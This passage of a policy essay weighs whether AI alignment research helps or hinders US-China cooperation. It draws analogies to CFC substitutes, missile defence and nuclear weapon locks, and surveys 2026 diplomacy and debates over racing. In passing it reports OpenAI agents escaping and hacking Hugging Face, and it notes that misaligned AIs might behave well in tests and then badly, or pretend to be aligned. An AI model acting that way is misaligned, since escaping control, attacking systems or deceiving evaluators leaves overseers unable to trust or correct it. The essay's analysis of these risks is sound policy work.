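Dugoua sees the treaty and the technology as helping each other in turn. The first target was modest because a full ban was too expensive for governments to agree to in 1987. As research made substitutes cheaper and more practical, governments agreed to complete bans in 1990 and 1992. The simple model above shows the same pattern. Once the cost of cuts has halved, the ten countries could raise their target from 5 to 7. Each would gain 38.8 from the treaty instead of the original 28, and would still gain less by leaving than at the start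 (6.3 instead of 8).

Barrett's theory therefore describes the original protocol better than what came after it. The protocol may have been close to what governments and companies were prepared to do anyway, but it made possible later agreements that went well beyond that.

### What separates the cases

| Fix | Whom it protects | Which cost it lowers | How expectations compared with performance |
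|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Its owner | The owner's cost of having no agreement | Soviet leaders feared it more than their scientists did |
| Adaptation | Mostly those who pay for it | The cost of having no agreement | Varies, but people can often see whether it works |
| Solar geoengineering | Potentially everyone, though not equally | The cost of having no agreement | Unknown, since nobody has used it at scale |
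| CFC substitutes | Everyone | The cost of complying | Users switched faster than DuPont expected |

A fix that protects only its owner can make rivals feel less safe, and they may respond by building more weapons or refusing to disarm. A fix that might protect everyone, such as geoengineering, could still weaken a treaty on emissions by making the treaty's failure easier to bear.

The second distinction, between fixes that make compliance cheaper and fixes that make the lack of an agreement less harmful, seems the most useful for predicting what governments will do. CFC substitutes made it cheaper for companies to obey a rule but were of little use to them if there was no rule. Missile defence and climate adaptation are useful with or without an agreement, and often more useful without one.

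People's expectations of a technical fix can affect cooperation as much as its performance does. The Reykjavik talks broke down over a missile shield that didn't exist and that Soviet scientists thought they could defeat. In Raimi and colleagues' survey, just reading an optimistic text about geoengineering weakened people's support for cutting emissions. A fix that doesn't work can therefore still weaken an agreement, leaving people protected by neither.

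These distinctions come from a handful of cases that differ in many other ways, so they are more useful as questions to ask about a new technology than as general rules.

### Is alignment more like a shield or a substitute?

Alignment is much more like a CFC substitute than a missile shield in one respect: its inventor would have a selfish reason to share it. A method that keeps any developer's AI under control would protect everyone if all developers used it. Otherwise, people at a company whose own AI is perfectly safe could still be killed by another developer's AI. A country with a perfect missile shield would have no such reason to help its rivals.

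But alignment also makes AI do what its owner wants. If the United States learned to control a very powerful military AI, China would face less risk of an accident but more risk of a deliberate attack. Sharing the method would protect both countries from accidents but not from deliberate attacks. A Chinese leader might therefore see American progress in alignment much as Gorbachev saw SDI, especially if it came just before the United States planned to deploy a stronger system. An American offer to share alignment methods would also have to be more believable than Reagan's offer to share SDI. The United States faced a related question about safety devices for nuclear weapons.

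Alignment research that lowers the alignment tax makes a safety rule easier to comply with and so easier to accept, just as better substitutes made it easier to ban CFCs. But research that only makes an unrestrained race less deadly is more like climate adaptation, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model such research weakened restraint.

Companies that are good at alignment could come to support regulation. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly because it expected to beat its rivals at making substitutes, and Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for such coalitions of "the green and the greedy". An AI company with the best safety methods might likewise welcome a standard that others would struggle to meet. But the company might shape the standard around its own methods, whether or not they were the safest.

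Overestimating progress in alignment research could do more harm than the research does good. Suppose racing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, an agreement would cut this to 10%, and a government will sign only if the agreement removes at least 15 percentage points of risk. The agreement removes 30 points, so the government signs. Now suppose research has cut the risk from racing to 30%. An agreement would still remove 20 points, so a well-informed government would sign. But a government that believes the risk has fallen to 20% would expect the agreement to remove only 10 points, and would refuse. The world would then face a 30% risk instead of 10%, even though the research made racing safer.

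The climate surveys are somewhat encouraging, because people who read balanced information about geoengineering became less confident in an easy technical solution. Hearing about emergency measures to contain dangerous AI might have a similar effect. Failures can also help, as when support for pacing grew after OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents. Optimistic claims about technical fixes are the greater worry, because AI companies have products to sell and governments may prefer to believe that they don't need to slow down.

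Researchers have reason to publish honest evidence about how well alignment methods work, including where they fail. Holding back good methods to keep governments frightened would leave everyone in more danger if no agreement came, and governments might then trust researchers less about the remaining risks.

### Where the analogies break

An engineer can test whether a new refrigerant cools by putting it in a refrigerator. Companies also had to test the CFC substitutes for toxicity and environmental damage, but they could do so before the old chemicals disappeared. A clever misaligned AI, however, might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Governments could therefore be wrong about alignment for longer than they could have been about CFC substitutes, and with much worse results.

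CFCs also made up only 2.2% of DuPont's revenue in 1986, and a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Frontier AI is central to the companies that develop it, and governments want it for their armed forces. Even a low alignment tax could seem high to a company or country that feared losing its lead.

The ozone layer thinned slowly enough for governments to start with a modest target and tighten it twice in five years. If AI capabilities keep advancing as fast as they have in 2026, there may not be time for several rounds of negotiation. A first agreement would then have to be stricter than the original Montreal Protocol, which would make it harder to reach.

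The comparison with missile defence is also misleading because a better shield gives the rival more to fear, while alignment research that prevents accidents benefits both sides. A rival who understood this would want that research to succeed. But the same research may also make the AI a better weapon.

Trade restrictions might carry over to AI better. Members of the Montreal Protocol could punish outsiders because outsiders wanted to trade in CFCs and the products made with them. Countries need advanced chips to develop frontier AI, and members of an AI agreement could refuse to supply them to outsiders. But this would work only if the countries in the chip supply chain joined, and a country with a large stock of chips could hold out for some time.

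A binding AI agreement might also lead to more alignment research, much as the Montreal Protocol seems to have led to more CFC substitutes. Companies would have more reason to look for cheap ways to meet a safety standard if they expected every competitor to meet it too. They would have less reason if they expected the standard to be dropped soon, as chemical companies expected of CFC rules in 1981. But chemists already knew which two families of molecules were likely to contain a substitute, whereas nobody has a comparable list for aligning a superintelligence. Stronger incentives would therefore widen the search without ensuring that it succeeds.

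## Can rival countries share alignment research?

When rival countries share alignment research, they advance alignment and cooperate at the same time. More research gives them more to share, and sharing lets more developers use each result. Suppose an American and a Chinese company each have an independent 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, and an American method would cut the risk to 5% for a company that uses it. Without the method, the overall risk is 36%. It falls to 24% if only the American company uses the method, and to just under 10% if both do.

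The United States would therefore make itself safer by giving the method away, even if it cared nothing about China. But this assumes that the Chinese company uses the method only to reduce its risk. If the company also used it to deploy a stronger system, so that its risk fell only to 15%, sharing would cut the overall risk from 24% to about 19%, and the United States would face a stronger competitor.

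### What a country gives away

Much safety research already crosses borders because researchers publish it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors, and companies keep some of their methods secret. The hard question is whether governments should encourage companies to share those methods too.

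Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of joint safety work. It might make AI more capable everywhere, as reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably did. It might help the weaker country catch up. It might expose other secrets, since nobody can estimate how well an AI could attack a power grid without knowing the grid's weaknesses. A partner might also use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

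The first two risks are a particular problem for alignment research because, to explain how it trained a model to be honest, a company may have to reveal much of its general training method.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has faced a similar choice about nuclear weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the military to fit locks to American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links (PALs), prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without the right code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would be just as deadly as one launched on Moscow's orders.

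The United States told the Soviets about its permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's top lawyer, described American safeguards in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The United States shared the basic design but kept its codes and warhead details secret. Bucknall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), explain that both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and that early PALs were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

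Later PALs were much harder to share. Engineers built them deep into the warhead, so explaining them fully could reveal how the warhead worked. In the 1990s the United States considered sharing PAL technology with China and decided against it. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did work together for a few years on a less sensitive problem, how to guard and keep track of nuclear material. The collaboration ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

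Pakistan's case was similar. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent about $100 million on training and equipment to protect Pakistan's arsenal, including helicopters and night-vision goggles, but it withheld PALs. American officials worried about revealing weapon designs and breaking laws against helping other countries with nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

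Russia received the most help. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for fences, sensors and accounting systems at Russian nuclear sites, and for safer ways to transport warheads. Both countries kept their warhead designs secret, and Russia limited American access to its most sensitive sites. It helped that some of the scientists already knew one another. In 1988, American and Soviet teams had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to work out how to verify a treaty. Most of the security work ended in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea.

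Ding argues that whether rivals can share a technology depends on its complexity as well as the politics between them. An official can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but to share a complicated system, engineers have to work side by side and teach each other things nobody has written down. That requires trust and gives both sides more opportunities to learn secrets.

If Ding is right, countries should find it easiest to share alignment methods that are simple and don't depend on a particular company's models. For example, a short paper could explain a finding that a certain kind of training teaches models to deceive people. A method that works only with one company's data, code and training process would be harder to share, like the later, more complex permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing may therefore become harder as alignment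 research advances, unless researchers from rival countries get to know each other while the research is still fairly simple.

An alignment method could make an AI both more useful and easier to trust with dangerous work, whereas a PAL doesn't make a bomb more powerful. A government that trusts these locks may still feel safer deploying its bombs more widely.

### Which safety research is easiest to share?

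Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research against the four risks they identify. They conclude that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | Main worry about sharing | Work that should be safer to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Partners may learn about sensitive hardware or build in a way to cheat | Tools for confirming facts that both sides already know, developed in the open |
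| Protocols | Countries may push standards that favour their own companies | A common definition of an AI incident |
| Infrastructure | Shared chips and software can also serve capability research | General software for running safety tests |
| Evaluations | Tests may reveal security secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Research on whether tests are reliable |

Evaluations are harder to share than they may seem. To find out what a model can do, testers look for prompts and tools that bring out its best performance, and a rival could use the same methods to improve its own models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress.

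These are expert judgments, and Bucknall and colleagues don't claim to have found the best areas for cooperation or compared the benefits. Their four areas also leave out most technical alignment research, and the areas that look easiest to share may be easy partly because they do little to change the models.

Scientists from rival countries have tried to agree on a wider agenda. Chinese and Western scientists called for joint work on verification at the 2024 Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series. American and Chinese researchers have since written about verification together in the Safe AI Forum's November paper. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025, written by researchers from several countries including the United States and China, is much broader. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems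 after deployment, and points out that even competitors can gain from sharing some of this work. Building trustworthy systems includes alignment itself, but a list of shared priorities doesn't oblige any company to reveal how it trains its models.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leading country could also trade knowledge for concessions. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't making weapons.

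In each period of the model, a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research has a chance ν of producing a discovery and a chance ϕ of causing an accident that lowers each state's payoff by λ. A discovery is worth α per period to a state that has it alone, and α/2 to each state if both have it. Each new discovery by the leader has probability θ of being transformative AI, which ends the race, benefiting the winner and harming the loser in every later period.

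Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Accidents are also rarer, because only one state experiments and it shares only what it has already tested. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

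No outside authority enforces this arrangement. The laggard stays out of the race because it would stop receiving technology if it raced, and the leader keeps sharing because the laggard could rejoin the race if the sharing stopped. The arrangement therefore holds only if the gap between them is the right size. The next table shows what happens in Stafford and Trager's main example, where the gap is the number of discoveries the leader is ahead by.

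| Gap | Would the leader share? | Would the laggard hold back? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No, it has a good chance of winning | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Bargain |
| 3 or more | No, it expects to win anyway | Yes | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would keep researching however far behind it fell. If they are less valuable, a laggard far enough behind either accepts a bargain or gives up without one. If they are extremely valuable, no bargain is possible, whatever the gap between the rivals.

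High stakes can make the leader more willing to share. In the example, transformative AI reduces the loser's payoff by 4 per period. If the reduction were only 1, the laggard would accept a bargain at any gap, but the leader wouldn't share at all because it would have too little to fear from a race.

The model also implies a simple rule for when a leader would help a rival that has no hope of catching up but would go on researching alone. The leader keeps sharing if

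λϕ ≥ α/2.

The left side is the average damage that the rival's accidents would do to the leader per period. The right side is what the leader gains per period by keeping one discovery to itself. In the example, the damage is 0.25 and the gain is 0.45, so the leader withholds. With future payoffs discounted by 5% per period, withholding one discovery is worth 9 to the leader. The race that follows reduces its payoff by only about 6.7, of which 2.8 comes from accidents and 3.9 from the rival making discoveries slightly faster than the leader would have shared them.

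Alignment progress can therefore weaken this kind of bargain. If the laggard learned to do its research more safely, λϕ would fall, and a leader with a big lead would have less reason to keep sharing. The same problem appeared with pacing.

### Can the bargain survive cheating?

Stafford and Trager test whether the bargain holds when one state can't see what the other is doing. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. The bargain sometimes holds anyway, because a laggard that expects transformative AI to be far off may not think secret research is worth the expense, and because an accident would expose the research.

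In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share one on a fixed schedule. This arrangement can work too, but it can end if the leader goes so long without a discovery that it has nothing left to share, because the laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

If the leader pays the laggard to stop racing but shares no technology, the gap between them keeps growing. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that sees this coming will rejoin the race while it still has a chance, so the deal may never start. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close, but in some cases only money works.

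The main historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons, several of them close to being able to build a bomb, objected to being permanently divided from those that had them. The superpowers then added articles that protected peaceful nuclear work and committed them to sharing civilian technology. Only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, though about 40 can build them.

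Historians disagree about how much the sharing mattered. Stafford and Trager cite one historian who doubts that the United States intended a trade. They also cite studies which found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. But after India's nuclear test in 1974, suppliers began to demand that recipients join non-proliferation agreements, and this persuaded some countries to join.

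The treaty is also a poor precedent for the United States and China. The superpowers offered civilian technology to weaker countries, and neither gave up its own nuclear weapons in return for the other's reactors. A similar deal on AI would require China to accept permanent second place. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing already objects to safety measures that could stop it from catching up.

Offering alignment research also might not persuade China to stop racing, because a method that made Chinese AI safer without making it more useful would give China little reason to stop. China would most want methods that also raise capability, which the United States has the most reason to withhold. A bargain might have to include something else of value, such as access to commercial AI. Sharing safety methods could still help with a more equal agreement, for example by making it easier for the follower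 to match the leader's safety research.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Official cooperation is much more modest. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but didn't formally set one up. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks didn't cover American chip export controls and that Beijing hadn't yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

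It accepted within a week, during Xi's visit to Washington, where the two governments also formally agreed to the dialogue. The next round was due in November, according to Xinhua.

Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. Such an exchange is closer to sharing safety research than an alert system is, but it would mostly cover protocols and evaluations, and nobody has announced joint research on alignment.

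Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

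It is less clear whether the dialogue itself held a session. Bessent said in November that it had begun, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session or published results from one by early December. The summit may have taken the place of a separate session. Two days before the leaders met, public statements also hadn't explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

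### The case against expecting much

Sceptics can point out that the two countries kept competing throughout the talks. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models without permission, which means training their own models on the American models' output. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. Then, just before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

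Each government could therefore suspect the other of using safety talks to gain an advantage. Chinese officials might see American proposals as a way to preserve the American lead, especially since Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. American officials might worry that Chinese scientists would use joint projects to learn how the best American models work. Even Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, thinks a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

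If Chinese companies can copy American capabilities, as the accusations of theft suggest, refusing to share safety methods won't keep China far behind, and it may leave Chinese developers with powerful models and weaker safeguards. This strengthens the case for sharing safety methods that add little capability, but not for sharing those that would help a rival build a stronger model. It also won't persuade a government that regards any help to a thief as a reward.

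The leaders also disagree about what the talks are for. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both could still want an alert system. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system only requires the two countries to admit that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first.

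But earlier direct lines between Washington and Beijing have been unreliable. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that an AI channel would do much to reduce competition and notes that it leaves out the private sector. That is a serious gap. OpenAI's own agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and a government can't warn its rival about an incident like that until the company reports it.

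## Which should come first when money, people and time are short?

An incident channel and promised guardrails don't give anyone more time for research, so governments, companies and donors have to choose what to do before they know whether the United States and China will agree to slow down. Even people who take the dangers of AI seriously make very different choices.

### Get ahead, then make it safe

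Suppose a company is 18 months ahead of every rival. It can stop improving its models for a year and spend that time on alignment without a treaty or anyone's permission, and still be in front. A company that is two weeks ahead would fall behind if it did the same.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a well-known argument for winning the AI race. *Against racing to AGI*, which disagrees with him, quotes his claims that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival is at stake. On this view, a treaty with China is unlikely to come in time, and losing would be a catastrophe even if the winning AI were perfectly aligned.

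Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts the American lead over China at several months or more. It argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. The paper cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

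Anthropic also thinks a big US lead would make AI safer, because when rivals are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. Chinese developers disclose less about safety. As of last year, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. Anthropic supports safety talks with China but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic would profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

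Gan's model gives the idea some support. In it, a leader that pauses alone for a year and switches its research chips to safety work cuts the risk almost as much as a joint pause does. But this result depends on Gan's assumption that the winner ends the danger from both countries.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put more weight on coordination since he called for pacing in September. In November, he wrote that Anthropic's strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He still wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he now says a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, although he doubts it would last.

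### What can a lead buy?

A lead helps alignment only if it is longer than the extra research takes. If researchers need three more months than a race would give them, the current American lead may be enough. If they need 18 more, the United States would need the lead Anthropic hopes for. If they need ten more years, no plausible lead is long enough.

The leader also has to keep its lead while it waits. *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five can stop attacks by the best-resourced governments. A rival that stole the leading model could catch up almost at once, and one that expected to be dominated might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

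It is also unclear how big a lead a country needs before it can control others. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that it might need to be 15 levels of capability ahead, not just one. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

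Anthropic expects a lead in AI to help the United States negotiate. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will reject any deal on pacing that leaves it permanently second, and wants Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. These views are compatible if the United States is willing to bargain with its lead, but they conflict if it wants a treaty that preserves it. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a leader becomes less willing to wait for its rival as the gap grows, so a country with a large lead may be less interested in using the bargaining power that comes with it.

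### Agree first

MIRI thinks no realistic lead would be long enough for the necessary research, which Barnett and Scher expect may take decades. If it does take that long, it hardly matters who is ahead.

They also list seven things a US national project to win the race would have to do: stay ahead, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits in hardware or software, avoid building misaligned systems, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent an authoritarian takeover at home. Even if the project had an independent 80% chance of doing each, it would do all seven only 21% of the time. The 80% is invented, and success at one task might make others easier, but a plan with this many requirements needs good odds on every one.

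A worldwide halt also has demanding requirements, and many people think governments will never accept one. Barnett and Scher therefore want governments to start by building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development if they decide to. People who don't share MIRI's fears could support this, because the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism and other threats. Governments could build the switch without agreeing now on whether a halt will be necessary.

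MIRI has followed its own advice. It worked on alignment for most of its history, but in mid-2023 it began moving towards policy and public communication. It still considers alignment essential but doesn't expect researchers to finish in time unless governments stop the race first.

### Work on both, in the right order

Carlsmith and the AI Futures Project also want restraint, but they give research a bigger part in it. Researchers need the time that an agreement would provide, and the agreement could not end without their work. As in Plan A, governments would prepare ways to check compliance, agree to slow down, and let capabilities rise as safety work allows.

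Supporters of this approach have to believe that alignment will take longer than a race allows, but not that it is nearly impossible. They also have to believe that governments can manage several difficult steps in a row. There may be no agreement if verification is ready but political support is missing. Even with an agreement, much of the extra time may be wasted if researchers don't yet know how to use it.

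Even if one effort comes first, the two therefore have to overlap. Some alignment research has to happen before an agreement, so that researchers know which experiments to run once they have more time. Work on verification also has to start early, because the Oxford Martin School expects it to take a few years.

### Does racing undermine safety research?

People who put leading the AI race first usually expect safety research to make the race survivable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes much of this research less useful. They borrow a simple model from Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI's capabilities stay within the range the developer knows how to handle. The developer can use evaluations to detect when it is about to leave that range, but this helps little if it won't stop.

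This applies to a lot of the field. Companies test models for dangerous abilities and audit them for hidden goals so that someone can act on the results. Methods for containing untrusted AIs also work only up to a certain level of capability, so the developer has to stop at that level.

Racing also gives researchers less time with each generation of models. Suppose a new generation normally arrives every 12 months and researchers learn ten useful things a month from the current one. They learn 120 things before the next arrives. If racing doubles the pace of development, they learn only 60, so they know less by the time models reach any given level of capability. A race tends to pull people and computing power away from safety work too.

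*Against racing to AGI* also gives its opponents' best reply, which is that alignment research may need better models, both to study and to do the research. If so, slowing capabilities also slows alignment. Amodei's comparison of early models to bacteria supports this reply.

The reply shows that time with a strong model is more useful than time with a weak one. But racing only gets researchers to the strong model sooner, without giving them longer with it. A better plan for a racer would be to hurry through the early levels, where there is little to learn, and then stop for as long as possible once AIs can do good alignment research. That could work for a country with a large lead and the discipline to stop, but it would be very risky for one that had spent years telling itself it couldn't slow down.

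Supporters of racing can also say that a rival country will race whatever their own country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss this argument using a table of payoffs. Supporters might give each country 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing together to 1 and for racing alone to 3, to account for the dangers of a race and doubts about the value of winning.

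They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the strict sense. With their numbers, racing does as well as restraint against a patient rival and better against a racing one (1 instead of 0), so it is never the worse choice. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

If China is certain to race when the United States does, restraint is better as long as the chance that China races even if the United States holds back is below two-thirds. With the payoffs that supporters of racing might choose, that chance has to be below one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but in both calculations the decision depends on how much influence the United States has over China.

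In 2025 they thought it had a good deal, because a full race hadn't started. Governments were investing little in frontier systems, and many of the best models were open for anyone to download. This evidence looks weaker now, because Anthropic reports that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones private.

### Aligned with whom?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects to treating alignment as good in itself. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argues that researchers would like to find a technical field that is certain to help humanity, so that they needn't think about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He argues that no field, including alignment, is certain to help, because a method's effect depends on who uses it and for what.

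One commenter on *Safety isn't safety without a social model* suggested aligning AI with human flourishing instead of its user's wishes. Critch agreed with that aim but replied that nobody can tell whether even this research will help unless they have some idea of how people will use it. For example, a company might use a new method to make its AI kinder to customers, or to persuade a regulator to approve a system that nobody fully understands.

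Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that alignment directly removes only one of the five catastrophic risks they consider, that of AI rebelling. A small group could still use an obedient AI to take over the world. A country that expected its rival to get such an AI first might start a war to prevent it. Repeated disruption could bring down institutions, and competition could lead people to hand over more and more power to AIs that do exactly what each user asks. They add that people might be more likely to misuse AI if they learned that it was unlikely to rebel, so reducing one risk may increase another.

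Two countries could therefore each have a perfectly aligned military AI and still destroy each other. This is a strong argument for agreements on how countries use AI, which neither a technical lead nor a temporary pause would provide. It is a weaker argument against alignment research, because rivals with misaligned military AIs would face the same danger of war and could also lose control of their AIs.

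Partial progress on alignment may be the most dangerous kind. The talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* describes a "ditch of danger" between useless systems and trustworthy ones. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as its alignment improves, it becomes valuable before it becomes safe. Its owner then takes the profits while everyone shares the risk. In the talk's example, a system earns a billion dollars but has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. Ten thousand such deployments would carry a combined risk of about 1%.

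*Want to win the AGI race?* uses a similar link between alignment and deployment to reach a much more hopeful conclusion. It predicts an intense public reaction to very advanced AI, like the pandemic lockdowns, that could block deployment unless developers had a convincing solution to alignment. A company that wanted to win would then have a selfish reason to solve the problem. However, if a flawed solution could also convince people, alignment research might remove the last obstacle to a dangerous deployment.

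### Where the disagreements come from

Most of the disagreement comes down to four facts that nobody knows yet.

| View | How hard is alignment? | When will dangerous systems arrive? | How likely is an agreement? | How much does a lead help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead first | Months of extra work, perhaps a year or two | Soon | Unlikely in time | A lot, if it is a year or more |
| Agree first | Possibly decades of work | Soon | Possible if leaders understand the danger | Very little |
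| Both in sequence | Years, with help from AIs | Before research is ready | Possible with preparation | Some, but not enough |
| Alignment is not enough | Could be easy or hard | Matters less | Needed to prevent conflict | May make domination or war more likely |

A 2024 comparison of three AI strategies varies the first two of these facts. Barnett and Scher name it as one of the two works most similar to their own. In Cooperative Development, governments regulate AI and careful developers use it to build defences before dangerous systems spread. In Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI labs and tries to win the race. In a Global Moratorium, countries stop developing AI above a certain level of capability.

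Suppose first that alignment is easy, so that today's methods need only small improvements to work on much stronger systems. If those systems are about four years away, the comparison favours Strategic Advantage. The main dangers are then misuse and conflict, and a single controlled project could keep the most dangerous abilities out of circulation. There would be little time for ordinary regulation to work or for defences to spread. An agreement would add little to alignment but might prevent a war.

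If alignment is just as easy but there is more time, Cooperative Development becomes the better choice, because starting a race 20 years early would raise tensions and speed up the technology for no good reason. With much less time, a moratorium becomes more attractive, because society couldn't prepare even for AIs that do what their owners want.

Now suppose that alignment is very hard, and that any system trained with current methods starts to seek power once it is smarter than people. If dangerous systems are four or even ten years away, only a moratorium makes sense, because whoever won the race would be the first to lose control. If they are more than 20 years away, Cooperative Development is again the best option, since researchers might make a breakthrough in that time and people could use safer AI while they waited.

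These judgments assume that all three strategies are possible and equally attractive in other respects. But in the comparison, a moratorium ranks as the hardest to bring about and Cooperative Development as the easiest. The difficulty of alignment and the timing of dangerous systems may also depend on policy, since a race brings those systems sooner and research can make alignment easier.

Cases of moderate difficulty are the hardest to judge, because AIs might pretend to be aligned and governments might not know which case they were in. It then matters how easily governments can change course. According to the comparison, they could move from Cooperative Development to either of the other strategies. They could also leave a moratorium, though a stock of new chips might make restarting dangerous. Strategic Advantage is much harder to leave, because rivals will have started racing and will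 no longer trust an offer to stop.

Suppose that racing gives an 80% chance of a good outcome if alignment is easy but only 5% if it is hard, while starting with cooperation and tightening the rules if necessary gives a 70% chance if alignment is easy and 40% if it is hard. Racing is then better only for someone who is more than about 78% sure that alignment is easy. These figures are made up, but they show why a person who thinks alignment is probably easy might still prefer to start with cooperation. Research that measures how hard alignment is would also be valuable, because governments need to find out early enough to tighten the rules.

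### Where the money and people are

Donors face a narrower choice, because they can't decide whether a country races. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety. Together they gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, although this counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation is expected to give another $250 million, but it hadn't published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November.

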